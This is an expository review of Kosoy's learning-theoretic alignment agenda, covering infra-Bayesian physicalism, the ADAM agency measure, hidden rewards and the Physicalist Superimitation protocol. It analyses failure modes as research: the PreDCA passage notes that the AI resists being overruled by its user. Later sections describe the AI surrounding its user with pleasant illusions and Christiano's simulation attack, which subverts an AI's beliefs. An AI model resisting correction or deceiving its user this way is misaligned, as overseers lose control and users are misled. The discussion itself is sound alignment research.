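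They also argue that an AI under this constraint might do little damage in practice. It would choose wrongly between the end of everything and something even worse, but it would face that choice only if something had already gone badly wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them bad, though it would seldom have a reason to. The exception they mention is an AI that seeks a compromise between Alice and Bob by giving each a separate world, where Alice's world contains things that Bob would consider atrocities. This defence leaves out a more ordinary danger. An AI may simulate people to predict them, and under the monotonicity principle it would have no reason of its own to avoid simulating their suffering.

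### The repair

Kosoy sketched a solution in a short 2024 note, and Ogren worked it out in full in 2025, crediting her with the mathematics. The new version defines a hypothesis directly as a belief about pairs (y, α). It requires y to belong to α and applies the replacement test to the belief itself. Roughly, this means the agent can't be confident of a program's output unless the universe runs the program. If the output of one program determines whether a second one runs, the universe must be running the first. Ogren proves a version of this last property in which a program with more than two possible outputs may run only in part.

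The *conservative bridge transform* turns a physical theory into such a hypothesis. It starts with Br(Θ), now called the liberal transform, keeps only the contributions in which α is as large as possible, and then adds whatever the definition of a hypothesis requires. In effect, a program counts as running only if the theory implies that it must be.

With the lamp that is always off, the liberal transform allows α to be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}. The conservative transform keeps only {0, 1}, which means that the program isn't running. With the lamp that copies the output, {0, 1} was never possible, so the program counts as running under both transforms. If the program is the mind in agony, the loss under the conservative transform is 0 with the first lamp and 10 with the second, so the agent has a reason to prefer the first.

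The agent would also have a reason to avoid *mindcrime*, which is harm to a mind inside a computation. It could still reason about people in outline. If a certain experience would be unpleasant in every universe in α, even though the details differ, the agent knows that it is unpleasant without anyone having had it. Ogren concedes that such caution could interfere with learning, and suggests that the agent might have to disregard what happens on one trusted computer.

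Ogren proves that the conservative transform always yields a valid hypothesis and leaves valid hypotheses unchanged, so every valid hypothesis can arise in this way. Mixing valid hypotheses, or taking what they have in common, also yields a valid hypothesis. Some valid hypotheses assert that certain programs aren't running, so the repair provably removes the monotonicity principle.

It also gives up one of the properties proved in 2021. Suppose there are two computational universes, 1 and 2, and a single physical state. An agent that knows nothing allows every combination, and under the conservative transform it firmly concludes that physics has no connection to the computation, so α is {1, 2}. If the agent then becomes certain that universe 1 is right, α becomes {1}. The more precise belief leads to a conclusion that the vaguer one excluded. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in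 2021 and set it aside for this reason, because they expected it to interfere with learning.

We don't yet know whether infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) removes the agent's privileged viewpoint. According to Ogren, the biggest gap in IBP is now the lack of a learning theory. Researchers still have to define regret for physicalist agents in a way that permits learning, and then prove regret bounds. Kosoy thinks part of the old principle will survive in such a theory, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can never confidently learn that it isn't. An agent that wants to prevent suffering could then have the right goal but never be able to confirm that it had succeeded.

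Kosoy has proposed a definition of learning for such agents. A Learner experiments with computations on a Simulator and then writes a program, which a Controller runs in the outside world. The Learner studies computations because traps make it impossible in general to learn about physics by trial and error. The gap between the average loss over N stages of training and the best attainable loss should shrink towards zero as N grows. The definition ignores the side effects of the experiments, including any mindcrime, because unlimited experimentation is usually impossible if the agent has to take them into account. She has not published a proof that any agent satisfies the definition.

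Kosoy has also sketched an alternative for the case in which humans are Cartesian agents. The AI would regard itself as an ordinary part of the universe but treat the user as privileged, so its loss could depend on the user's actions and observations without any monotonicity constraint. This would again require a bridge rule, but for the user instead of the AI. She argues that this is acceptable because any false hypothesis that misled the AI in this way would be just as convincing to the user.

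### A test on quantum mechanics

The original framework assumes a set of physical states, which suits classical physics. Quantum theory describes the world with a wavefunction, and the *Born rule* turns it into probabilities for the result of any one measurement. The rule gives no joint probabilities for quantities that nobody can measure together, such as a particle's exact position and momentum.

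Physicists disagree about what this means. In the *Copenhagen interpretation*, each observation makes the wavefunction collapse to match the result. This predicts what an observer will see, but Kosoy objects that it gives no definite expected utility for an agent that cares about anything beyond its own observations. In the *many-worlds interpretation*, the wavefunction never collapses and every result occurs in some branch of reality. She objects that this gives an observer no clear reason to expect one branch over another.

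In *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Szűcs applied the bridge transform to a simple model at Kosoy's suggestion. The agent consists of a policy and a quantum memory tape that records its actions and observations. It interacts with a quantum environment for a fixed number of steps, and their joint wavefunction never collapses. The physical state is a list of results for every possible measurement on the whole system. The Born rule fixes the probabilities for each measurement separately, but the agent's policy and the correlations between measurements remain completely open.

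The transform then shows which histories the universe runs the agent on. Because of monotonicity, the highest probability that some copy experiences a given history is always 1, so Szűcs studied the highest probability that no copy does. Contrary to the most direct hopes, this probability does not always match the Copenhagen prediction, and the agent may exist on several incompatible histories at once, as in the many-worlds interpretation.

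Szűcs did prove two bounds that tie the result to the Copenhagen probabilities. Suppose the agent measures 1,000 quantum coins, each with probability 1/2 of landing heads. The Copenhagen probability of fewer than 400 or more than 600 heads is less than one in a billion. The highest probability that no copy of the agent sees such a count is therefore close to 1, while the highest probability that no copy sees a count between 400 and 600 is close to 0. Kosoy concludes that any statistical test an agent could run would, in the long run, confirm the usual quantum predictions for every copy of the agent.

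Decisions follow the same pattern. A policy's loss can differ from its Copenhagen loss, and the gap can grow in proportion to time if an early step has lasting effects. Szűcs proves a weaker long-run relation for environments where the agent can always get from any state to any other.

Kosoy calls this a milestone and says she wasn't sure the approach would work until Szűcs filled in the details. The result is some evidence for the approach because it could have failed. But the model contains the Born rule from the start, so it doesn't explain where quantum probabilities come from. It does show that the right statistics reappear for each copy of the agent, even though the model assumes neither collapse nor a joint distribution.

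Oddly, the model also allows that a copy may be more certain to exist partway through a history than any of its possible continuations are, as if branches could disappear. Szűcs, who disclaims expertise in quantum interpretations, questions the bridge transform itself. Its definition allows any replacement of one computational universe by another, even though a computational universe is structured as a list of separate outputs. The theorems might survive a more natural definition, but nobody has yet settled on one.

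Kosoy argues against older interpretations of quantum mechanics by citing *Wigner's friend*, a thought experiment in which one physicist makes a measurement inside a sealed laboratory while another, outside, describes the whole laboratory by a wavefunction. She says that the Copenhagen interpretation gives the two physicists contradictory beliefs. One commenter thought she had overstated her case, replying that the physicists disagree only about when the collapse happened, not about any result that either of them observes. Kosoy expects IBP to give all observers consistent beliefs in such cases, but she has not fully formalized that claim. She also says that the quantum result still needs rechecking for the non-monotonic version of the framework.

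## Is there a formal account of agency and value?

Infra-Bayesian physicalism describes which programs the universe runs, but not which of those programs are agents or what the agents want. An AI meant to learn a person's values needs to know both. Kosoy proposes the *algorithmic descriptive agency measure* (ADAM), which scores how agentic a policy is and also suggests a way to infer the agent's goal. Her work on *hidden rewards* deals with goals about things the agent never observes.

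### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter's intelligence score for a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

Here V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of π in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy scores well if it gets high reward in many environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, so the score measures how close a policy comes to that ideal.

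The choice of universal computer can change the score drastically. A 100-bit difference in complexity is negligible for an object of a million bits, but it changes an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100. Suppose that on one computer, three quarters of the total weight goes to a world that gives the full reward to an agent that never moves and nothing to an agent that moves at the first step. An agent that sits still forever then gets at least 75% of the highest conceivable score, and any agent that moves at the first step gets at most 25%. On a computer that gives this world a weight of 2^(−100), almost any sensible agent could beat the idle one. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, no theorem usefully limits this effect.

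The score counts only observed reward, so an agent that skilfully pursues some other goal scores low. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) relaxes this restriction by extending AIXI to utility functions that assign a value to any history of actions and observations. Some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history, so the extension also has to assign values to histories that break off. If a hypothesis gives all possible next observations a total probability of 0.9, for example, some researchers interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's chance of dying. The extension allows many more goals, but they still depend only on the agent's own history, and someone still has to specify the goal in advance.

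### Any behaviour fits some goal

Any attempt to infer an agent's goal from its policy has to answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection that, whatever the agent believes, its policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards exactly that policy. Behaviour also doesn't separate goals from skill, since someone who loses every game of chess may be playing badly or losing on purpose.

Preferring the shortest explanation doesn't solve the problem. "A perfect planner who wants to do exactly this" takes only a few more bits to describe than the behaviour itself, and an explanation that combines ordinary goals with a long list of mistakes will often be no shorter.

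### How ADAM works

ADAM instead compares how hard it is to do as well as the agent does with how much it takes to describe the goal. The definition is

g(π) = the highest value, over all U and M, of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum is over all policies π′ whose expected utility is at least that of π. U is a computable utility function with values between 0 and 1. M is a universal computer, and it represents the agent's beliefs, because the expected utilities are calculated under the Solomonoff prior for M. K is Kolmogorov complexity on some fixed reference computer.

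The first term, min K(π′), is the length of the shortest program that serves the goal U at least as well as π does. If a trivial program does as well, the agent's success isn't impressive. The second term, K(U, M), is the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the beliefs together, which is large when the interpretation is contrived.

Suppose no program shorter than 10,000 bits behaves exactly like a certain delivery robot. With made-up numbers, three interpretations of the robot might compare as follows:

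| Supposed goal | Shortest program that does as well | Bits to describe goal and beliefs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver parcels quickly | 7,000 | 600 | 6,400 |
| Keep moving | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Do exactly what this robot does | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

The last goal fits the robot perfectly, but its description has to contain the robot's whole policy, so the two terms cancel. The same happens with a rock whose goal is to lie still. "Keep moving" has a short description, but a trivial program achieves it too. If no other interpretation scores higher than "deliver parcels quickly", the robot's score is 6,400.

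ADAM handles the chess player fairly well. Losing is easy, so a very short program loses as reliably as the player does, and ADAM gives almost no credit to the idea that the player wants to lose. It has more trouble with systematic errors. Suppose a bug makes the robot take a detour around every blue building. Adding "and stay away from blue buildings" to the goal might lengthen its description by only 40 bits. But the robot scores higher on this amended goal, and the shortest program that matches its score might now need 7,100 bits. The difference rises to 6,460, so the best interpretation treats avoiding blue buildings as something the robot values. People have habits like this too, and an AI that used ADAM to learn their values could preserve mistakes they would rather correct.

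An agent's beliefs and goals can also be impossible to tell apart. Suppose one person thinks rain is 80% likely, gains 1 from having an umbrella in the rain and loses 3 by carrying it on a dry day. Another thinks rain is 40% likely, gains 2 in the rain and loses 1 on a dry day. For both, the expected gain from carrying the umbrella is 0.8 and the expected loss is 0.6, so they always make the same choice. Kosoy therefore suggests trying to recover only the product of probability and utility when the prior is unknown too.

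### What is easy to prove

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists four properties of ADAM as easy to check:

- AIXI has an infinite score.
- A computable policy's score is at most its complexity, up to a constant. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency, which for the robot would be 6,400 out of 10,000.
- Computable policies can have scores as high as one likes, including some whose scores are about equal to their complexity.
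- Choosing a different reference computer changes every score by at most a constant.

To see why there is no upper limit, take a goal and a prior for which AIXI does better than any program. There are only finitely many programs shorter than n bits, so a computable policy can beat all of them by copying AIXI's moves for long enough. Among the policies that beat them all, choose the one with the shortest program. Any policy that does at least as well also beats them all, so its program can't be shorter than the chosen policy's. The first term therefore equals the chosen policy's complexity, which is at least n, and the second term doesn't depend on n.

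The last property on the list fixes the main flaw in the Legg-Hutter measure. ADAM has this property because it also infers the computer behind the agent's beliefs. But the constant can still matter in practice. If it is 500 bits, scores of 6,400 and 6,700 don't show which of two robots is more agentic.

Kosoy also considers measuring how rare good policies are, by replacing the first term with

log₂(1 / the probability that a random policy does as well),

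where simpler policies are more likely to be drawn. Another version averages over all interpretations instead of taking the best one. She doesn't know whether either agrees with ADAM up to a constant. She slightly prefers the original because she can't show that the others give any policy a score close to its complexity.

No program can compute ADAM, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues aimed for something more practical. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines a measure of goal-directedness for MDPs and causal models, and gives algorithms to compute it. They adapted the measure from a method for inferring rewards from behaviour, and it can show how strongly a system pursues a known utility function.

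### Why brute force scores badly

One reader of the 2023 article pointed out that some very capable agents would have low scores. A program can play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, and the rules and the search both have short descriptions. If together they take 5,000 bits, the perfect player's score can't be much above 5,000, which is less than the delivery robot's. The program would need far longer than the age of the universe to choose a move, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on running time. A crude approximation of AIXI that tries an enormous number of plans would also have a low score.

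Kosoy agreed that this was important and said she had been aware of it. She expects the present version of ADAM to be only a toy model. A realistic version would use a complexity measure that accounts for computing time, ideally one based on the frugal universal prior. ADAM therefore depends on a problem the agenda has not yet solved, and its present scores are of little use for judging real agents, whose skill is largely in choosing well without examining everything.

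### Random, rare and small agents

A program can't output a policy much more complex than itself, so a short program can't produce a policy with a high score. Coin flips remove that limit. A million flips almost certainly give a policy with a complexity of about a million bits, though one would expect such a policy to be aimless. Kosoy conjectures that for any program ϖ that turns a series of coin flips r into a policy,

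average of g(ϖ(r)) ≤ K(ϖ) + a constant.

In other words, no short program that uses randomness produces highly agentic policies on average. Kosoy wants a measure of agency partly to study how agents form by accident, for instance through evolution. But a simulation of evolution with random mutations is such a program, and it could be fairly short. If the conjecture is true, the creatures in the simulation would have low scores on average, however clever they were. That would be another sign that the measure has to take computing time into account.

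Kosoy also asks how densely the possible scores are spread. She wants a function f that grows as slowly as possible, such that for every n some policy has

n ≤ g(π) ≤ f(n).

If f(n) = n + 100 works, there are agents at every level. If only a very fast-growing function works, there could be wide gaps, with no policy scoring between a thousand and a million, for example.

If a finite automaton with n states can carry out a policy, the policy's score can't be much higher than the number of bits needed to write down the automaton's table, which is on the order of n log n. For example, an automaton with 1,000 states, two possible observations and two possible actions needs 2,000 entries of about 11 bits each, or 22,000 bits. Nobody knows whether the scores of finite automata ever come close to this limit. Kosoy asks whether, for infinitely many n, some automaton with n states has a score of at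 least a fixed fraction of n.

A commenter thought that no automaton of a given size would be hard to match, because a short program could try every automaton up to that size and imitate the best one. Kosoy replied that the program could not tell which was best, because performance under the Solomonoff prior is uncomputable. The commenter accepted this, and the question remains open.

### The uniqueness conjecture

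Suppose the agent's prior is known, and let g₀ be the version of ADAM that uses this prior and varies only the utility function. The natural candidates for the agent's goal are the utility functions that attain the highest value in g₀, or come close to it. But K still depends on a reference computer, so changing that computer might change which goal ranks highest. Kosoy expects this to happen for a rock, because nothing in its behaviour favours one goal over another. She hopes the goal becomes stable as the policy becomes more agentic.

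To simplify the question, she considered the extreme case in which g₀ is infinite and the policy is AIXI for some computable utility function. Even an ideal agent's behaviour can't determine its utility function completely, since a small change in a few rewards may make no difference to the best policy. She therefore asked only for *local equivalence*. Two utility functions u and v are locally equivalent if, for every infinite history x, there are a number of steps k and constants α > 0 and β such that

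u(y) = α · v(y) + β

for every history y that agrees with x over the first k steps. Once enough has happened, the two functions then differ only in their unit and zero point, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The conjecture in the 2023 article said that if one policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, those functions are locally equivalent.

A reader first suggested that squaring a utility function might break this, because the best outcome would stay the same. Kosoy answered that squaring changes expected values. An agent that values three outcomes at 0, 0.6 and 1 prefers a sure 0.6 to an even chance of 0 or 1, which is worth 0.5. After squaring, the sure outcome is worth 0.36 and the gamble is still worth 0.5, so the agent prefers the gamble.

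The same reader then suggested changing the utility of events that the policy never brings about. If an AI that plays Go assigned −1.01 instead of −1 to some weird position, its winning strategy would probably stay the same. Kosoy replied that the conjecture was obviously false as stated. One can set any utility function to 0 after some action that the policy never takes. The policy is still optimal, but no change of unit or zero point makes the two functions match. She added a note to the article that other versions of the conjecture might be true.

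One natural repair is to let utility depend only on observations, so that a function can't treat an outcome differently just because an untaken action preceded it. But a further comment gave a counterexample to this version too. An agent has a green button and a red button, and a light that starts out green. The prior gives a weight of 3/4 to a world where the light always takes the colour of the last button pressed. Let k be the number of times the light is green before it first turns red, and compare these two utility functions, chosen here as an example:

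u = 1 − 2^(−k) and v = 1 − 3^(−k).

After k greens, pressing green is worth at least 1 − (1/4) · 2^(−k) according to u, and pressing red at most 1 − (3/4) · 2^(−k). The same holds for v with 3 in place of 2. Always pressing green is therefore optimal for both functions. But u and v are not locally equivalent near the history in which the light stays green forever. There, u falls short of 1 by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, while v falls short by 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on, and no fixed factor turns one sequence into the other.

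The difference would matter to an AI acting on the agent's behalf with more options than the agent had. Suppose the AI can choose between a sure result of exactly two greens and a gamble that gives endless green with probability 0.6 and only one green otherwise. Under u, the gamble is worth 0.8 and the sure result 0.75, so the AI should gamble. Under v, the gamble is worth about 0.87 and the sure result 0.89, so it shouldn't. The agent's button presses don't show whether u or v is right.

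Always pressing green is a trivial policy, so its g₀ is finite. To have a chance of holding, the conjecture must therefore require a policy so demanding that no program can match it, and must also rule out arbitrary changes to the utility of events that the policy never causes. The commenter suspected that even an infinite g₀ wouldn't be enough, but found it hard to construct a counterexample with an uncomputable policy.

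One could also avoid the Go counterexample by comparing the two functions only on histories that the policy can produce. Uniqueness would then be easier to prove but much less useful, because a capable AI would often bring about situations that its user never could, and the theorem would not establish how the user values them.

ADAM also excludes some goals. A computable utility function has to be *continuous*, which roughly means that only finitely many events can change the total utility by more than any given amount. A utility function that is 1 if humanity never dies out and 0 if it ever does is not continuous, because we can't know from any finite stretch of history that humanity will last forever. One that gives less weight to later extinctions is continuous. Learning theorists usually discount the future, but someone who gives all future generations equal weight has values that this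 theory can't represent exactly.

### Hidden rewards

ADAM's utility functions still depend on the agent's actions and observations, which leaves the problem of value ontology unsolved. Infra-Bayesian physicalism offers one solution, in which utility depends on the computations the universe runs. Hidden rewards are a separate approach, closer to ordinary learning theory, and Kosoy thinks they may translate naturally into the physicalist framework.

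The agent first needs an *ontology*, the set of terms in which its goal is stated. Kosoy describes an ontology as an MDP that the agent observes only in part, with credal sets in place of exact probabilities. It contains:

- a set of states, such as "the region is healthy" and "the region is sick"
- a credal set for the starting state
- a rule that gives the agent's observation in each state
- a credal set for the next state, given the current state and the action

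She uses credal sets because the ontology is meant to leave open how the world works. A *hidden environment* fills in the details. Its states are more detailed than the ontology's and may include the weather and the number of mosquitoes. It also has exact probabilities and a rule that translates each of its states into a state of the ontology. The translation must preserve what the agent observes, and the translated probabilities must fall within the ontology's credal sets. A *hidden reward function* assigns a reward to each combination of ontology state and action, so the same goal applies in every hidden environment, however detailed.

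Regret and learnability are then defined as usual, but in terms of the actual state of the world. The aid agency in the example now incurs regret if it sends bed nets to a region that needed drugs, even though it will never learn whether its help worked.

Learning becomes harder, though. Suppose the agency sends either nets or drugs every month and never hears back. In one environment only nets keep the region healthy, and in the other only drugs do. There are no traps, because the agency can switch at any time and the region can always recover. But each month's choice is wrong in one of the two environments, so over 1,000 months any policy loses an average of at least 500 healthy months in one of them. Ruling out traps usually makes a small class like this one learnable when rewards are observable, but here the agency gets no information about which environment it is in.

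The theory of *partial monitoring* already fully covers such problems when actions have no lasting effects. In a game with finitely many actions and outcomes, the best achievable regret over T rounds is zero or grows like √T, T^(2/3) or T, depending on how much the observations reveal. If a monthly budget forces the agency to choose between helping and inspecting, the best achievable regret would typically grow like T^(2/3). Kosoy proposes extending this theory to environments with states.

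She already has one class of goals about unobserved things for which learning provably works, called *instrumental reward functions*. Such a function depends on how the environment would respond to each possible future course of action. For example, the agency might value being in a situation where a doctor, if sent, would report good health. It can value this even in months when it sends nobody, and it can learn to predict the report by sending a doctor now and then. But there is no simple, natural way to write such functions down, whereas "the region is healthy" is easy to state.

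Kosoy would like to combine the advantages of both by finding out which hidden rewards one can rewrite in this form. Let r(h) be the hidden reward after history h, and let I be everything that the environment would do from then on in response to the agent. She asks when there is a function R such that

R(h, I) = r(h)

in every hidden environment, where R may use only the part of h that the agent observed. Such a reward is *semi-instrumental*, because it depends on the past as well as on possible futures. If two hidden environments look the same in every past and possible future observation but differ in whether the region is healthy, no such R exists.

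An ontology can also restrict what the agent expects to see. If it has no state in which a sick region recovers overnight, an agent that uses it can't take reports of sudden recoveries at face value. Kosoy finds this undesirable, since the world may not fit the terms in which somebody states a goal. She calls an ontology *undogmatic* if it is compatible with every possible pattern of observations. The hard part is finding an undogmatic ontology and a reward function such that the agent can learn in the environments without traps and the reward isn't just a function of the agent's observations.

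Meeting only some of these requirements is easy. If the region's health has no connection to anything the agency sees, the ontology is undogmatic but the agency can't learn. If the latest report always shows the region's health exactly, the agency can learn but the reward is no longer hidden. Kosoy's first example that met every requirement used an instrumental reward function and took the environment's possible responses as the states. She didn't know then whether an ontology with finitely many states could also meet them all, but she later found a way to construct many examples, including finite ones.

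Hidden rewards may be easier to handle computationally. If the agent's history and the hypothesis together determine the current state, and the reward depends only on that state and the action, the agent can efficiently compute the best policy for a known hidden environment. Kosoy asks whether planning under uncertainty about the environment becomes tractable without traps, even for classes that the agent can't learn. Planning is trivial in the two-environment example. If an agency thinks nets are more likely to work, its best plan is always to send nets, even though it may never find out whether it was right.

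In a later review of the 2023 article, Kosoy reported that Szűcs had used her construction as the starting point for a theory of hidden rewards and had found some interesting combinatorial objects beyond it. The papers Kosoy has announced since then, on ambiguous online learning and robust decisions, deal with other parts of the agenda.

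## How far is Physicalist Superimitation from a usable protocol?

Physicalist Superimitation (PSI) is the agenda's proposed alignment protocol. The AI looks for its user in its model of the world, infers what the user wants and pursues it better than the user could. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents PSI as fairly speculative, and Kosoy thinks the case for a theory of agents is much more robust than the case for PSI, which is one application of it. The same theory could help researchers analyse other protocols, such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other before a human judge.

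She still sees two advantages in PSI. As far as she can tell, no other protocol has even an informal account of how to prevent inner misalignment robustly. PSI also restricts the AI's abilities less than competing protocols do, because the AI pursues goals in the world directly and doesn't have to predict humans or keep to plans that humans understand. That freedom would also make a mistake about the goals more dangerous.

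### The specification

In the simplest version, the AI takes each hypothesis in its prior and does the following:

1. It identifies all the agents in the universe that the hypothesis describes.
2. It picks out the user. If it finds no user, or more than one, it discards the hypothesis.
3. It infers the user's utility function.

It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over the remaining hypotheses, where utility under each hypothesis is that of the user it identifies. An optional last step replaces this choice with a bargain between the possible users.

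These steps define what the AI should achieve but don't give an algorithm for achieving it. Learning algorithms for small MDPs approach the best Bayesian behaviour without tracking every hypothesis. Kosoy hopes that some feasible algorithm can approximate PSI in a similar way, but she doesn't yet know what that algorithm would look like. The theory behind each step is also incomplete.

| Step | What it needs | What exists |
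|---|---|---|
| List the computations in each hypothesis | The bridge transform | A definition, with theorems for finite cases |
| Pick out the agents | A measure of agency for physical computations | Tentative definitions |
| Identify the user | An account of causality between computations | Informal proposals |
| Infer the user's goals | A proof that an imperfect agent's policy determines them closely enough | No such proof, and a refuted conjecture about ideal agents |
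| Choose a policy | A physicalist agent that learns and plans efficiently | No regret bound and no algorithm |
| Bargain (optional) | The users' beliefs as well as their goals | Nash's theory of bargaining, but no proven way to infer the beliefs |

### Detecting agents

An AI that only watched a person would face three problems. It would see what she did, but not what she would have done in other circumstances. It would also need to know where she begins and ends. Her inputs might be the light on her retinas or the electrical signals at the edge of her brain, and her inner monologue might or might not count as output. Finally, even if the designers chose a boundary, they would still have to point the AI to it. If they wired sensors to her muscles, the AI might learn to care about the sensors.

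PSI does not require anyone to draw the boundary by hand. The bridge transform shows which programs a hypothetical universe runs, and ADAM, Kosoy's measure of agency, scores how agentic each program is. Together they should give an *agent detector*, which lists the agents in any hypothesis. Since an agent is a program, the AI has access to the user's whole policy, including her responses to situations that never arose. If several programs fit the same agent, the AI would probably choose the one with the shortest description.

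Kosoy doesn't know how this would work out for actual humans. She speculates that a version of ADAM for metacognitive agents would treat part of a person's inner life as communication with an internal computer. The policy would then include some of the person's thoughts as well as their behaviour, which would give the AI more information. Testing the idea would require brain science as well as a more mature theory.

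### From precursors to a causal loop

In 2022 Kosoy called the protocol *Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance* (PreDCA). A precursor is any agent that could have prevented the AI from existing. This includes the engineer who switched it on, but also a cat that could have bitten through the power cable and aliens who could have invaded Earth long ago. The AI therefore had to sort its precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant ones. It would discard any hypothesis with a malign precursor, because that hypothesis probably described a simulation by a hostile agent. It would then pursue a combination of the goals of the remaining human precursors.

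Kosoy listed weaknesses in both main parts. She had no concrete plan for building the classifier, which would need a rough model of humans from neuroscience. The definition of a precursor also failed when a hypothesis states that the engineer switches the AI on. Supposing that the engineer doesn't do so contradicts the hypothesis, which leaves no consistent world in which to look for the AI. Kosoy suggested examining vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the engineer's choice open.

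She soon added a way to single out the user by causal closeness. It measures how much another agent's observations would reveal about an action the AI took at random. If the AI displays one of 16 symbols at random, the person at the screen receives 4 bits of information almost at once. A colleague next door who hears only whether the person laughed receives at most 1 bit, and later. In the other direction, the AI's camera picks up much of what the person does.

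The 2023 version relies on a short, tight loop between the AI and one person. The AI starts running in a room with that person, who can see everything it outputs, and early in its history it has no loop as short and tight with anyone else.

| | First version of PreDCA (2022) | PSI (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the AI serves | Humans among its precursors | One user |
| How it finds them | They could have prevented its existence | A tight causal loop |
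| Defence against false simulations | A classifier for malign agents | Agreement between the beliefs of AI and user |

To define causality between programs, Kosoy proposed applying the bridge transform twice. The first application shows which programs the universe runs. The second treats the running of certain programs, such as the user's, as if it were the physical state, and shows which other programs affect it. She saw two ways to connect the applications and wasn't sure which was right.

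Kosoy warns that for this step to work, the designers must set the threshold for agency correctly and make sure that the room contains no other agent. If a second person were standing behind the user and both passed the test, the true hypothesis would have two users, so the AI would discard it and have only false hypotheses left. A threshold that is too high for humans would have the same effect, because the true hypothesis would have no user.

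The AI infers goals only from the user as she was before it began to influence her, so it gains nothing by manipulating her into wanting something easier to provide. But she can't simply overrule it later. Kosoy considered this a weakness of PreDCA, because an AI that is confident it has found the right person and the right goals defers to the user only as far as those goals require. Kosoy thought good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning could reduce the danger.

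### How an imitator can do better

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers rewards from a person's behaviour, usually to perform a task as well as that person does, or better only by making fewer random errors. *Superimitation* is meant to pursue the person's goals much more successfully than they do.

Physicalist Superimitation faces a difficulty even if Kosoy can repair her uniqueness conjecture about ideal agents. Inference would presumably be exact only as the agency score approaches infinity, where the original agent already follows the best policy and there is nothing to improve. Below that limit there is room for improvement, but the inferred goals may be wrong. Suppose a user falls 10 points short of the best result by her own standards, while an AI that perfectly pursues its inferred goals falls 4 short. Its help gains her 6 points. But if she fell only 3 points short and the AI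 still fell 4 short, she would be better off without it.

Kosoy's answer is to give the AI resources that the user lacks. The user can then act almost as well as her resources allow, which should make her goals easy to infer, while the AI can still do better than she does.

Additional senses and actions are one such resource. The AI might translate its own richer observations into the user's terms and apply her utility function to them. But if she enjoys music, the AI could satisfy the function by giving itself the apparent experience of a person enjoying music. It could instead act alongside her and optimise what she observes, but it might surround her with pleasant illusions. It is also unclear how a real AI could observe everything she does. A solution to the problem of value ontology might remove the illusions. Kosoy would still find the result disappointing, because an AI whose only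 advantage is better equipment could lose out to AIs that also think better.

Kosoy prefers the AI's advantage over the user to be in computing power. If both are metacognitive agents, the AI can run programs faster than the user can, or run programs that the user can't run at all. For example, a user who plays chess badly because they can look only three moves ahead might get an AI that looks twenty moves ahead. In the mathematical limit, both could run every computation, but the AI would approach that limit sooner.

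So far this is only a direction for a theorem. It also makes the gaps in the uniqueness conjecture matter more, because a more powerful AI reaches more situations whose value the user's policy doesn't determine.

### Bargaining between possible users

Kosoy thinks adding up utilities across hypotheses is probably not the best way to combine them, because it doesn't encourage *acausal trade*, which is cooperation between parties who can't communicate but can each work out what the other would do. In her optional step, the AI also infers each possible user's beliefs and then chooses by *Nash bargaining*. This rule selects the policy with the largest product of gains over a fallback, which here is the policy the simple version would choose.

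Suppose the user is Ann under one hypothesis and Ben under another. Ann wants forests saved and Ben wants old buildings saved, whichever world is real. The simple version saves only forests in Ann's world and only buildings in Ben's, which is worth 10 to each of them. A second policy saves some of both in either world. Ann and Ben each lose 1 in their own world and gain 4 in the other's, so each ends up with 13. The product of their gains over the simple version is 3 × 3 = 9. A third policy gives Ann 16 and Ben 11. The sum is larger, but the product of the gains is only 6 × 1 = 6, so the AI chooses the second policy.

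The product also makes the choice less dependent on arbitrary units. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by 100 would increase every product by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged, whereas a simple sum would favour Ben heavily. Some dependence remains because the fallback comes from the simple version.

Bargaining may also be easier than it looks. Behaviour sometimes reveals only the product of a person's probabilities and utilities, but that product is enough to calculate an expected utility with the person's own beliefs. The simple version needs the two separately, because it combines the AI's beliefs with the user's utilities. In the earlier example, two people always carry an umbrella, but one expects rain with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4, and they have different utilities. An AI that puts the chance of rain at 0.6 would value carrying the umbrella at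 −0.6 for the first person and 0.8 for the second, so it would have to give them opposite advice even though it can't tell their behaviour apart.

### The simulation attack

The AI also needs the right beliefs, and Paul Christiano's simulation attack threatens these even if the goals are correct. Suppose an AI considers a universe with very simple laws, in which intelligent beings have enormous computing power. They want influence over other universes, so they simulate the situation of an AI that will have power in one of them, and they keep the simulated AI's observations somewhere that is easy to describe. The hypothesis "I am in that simulation" may then be shorter to describe than the true one, and it makes the same predictions until the simulators choose to depart from reality. At that moment the AI acts to please them, even though it is in the real world. The attack needs no signal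 between the universes, and it can work even if the simulators don't exist, as long as the AI finds the hypothesis convincing.

A Cartesian AI and its user can disagree about such a hypothesis even if both follow the same simplicity rule. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that describing ordinary physics and locating either of them in it takes 1,010 bits. The simulation takes 1,000 bits from the AI's viewpoint, because the simulators built it around the AI, but the user needs 60 more bits to locate herself in it.

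| | Ordinary physics | Simulation | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1,010 bits | 1,000 bits | Simulation favoured about 1,000 to 1 |
| User | 1,010 bits | 1,060 bits | Physics favoured about 10^15 to 1 |

Shared evidence doesn't settle the disagreement, because both hypotheses predict the same observations. Kosoy adds that even if both parties came to believe in simulations, they would often believe in different ones, each run by beings with a reason to simulate that party's viewpoint in particular.

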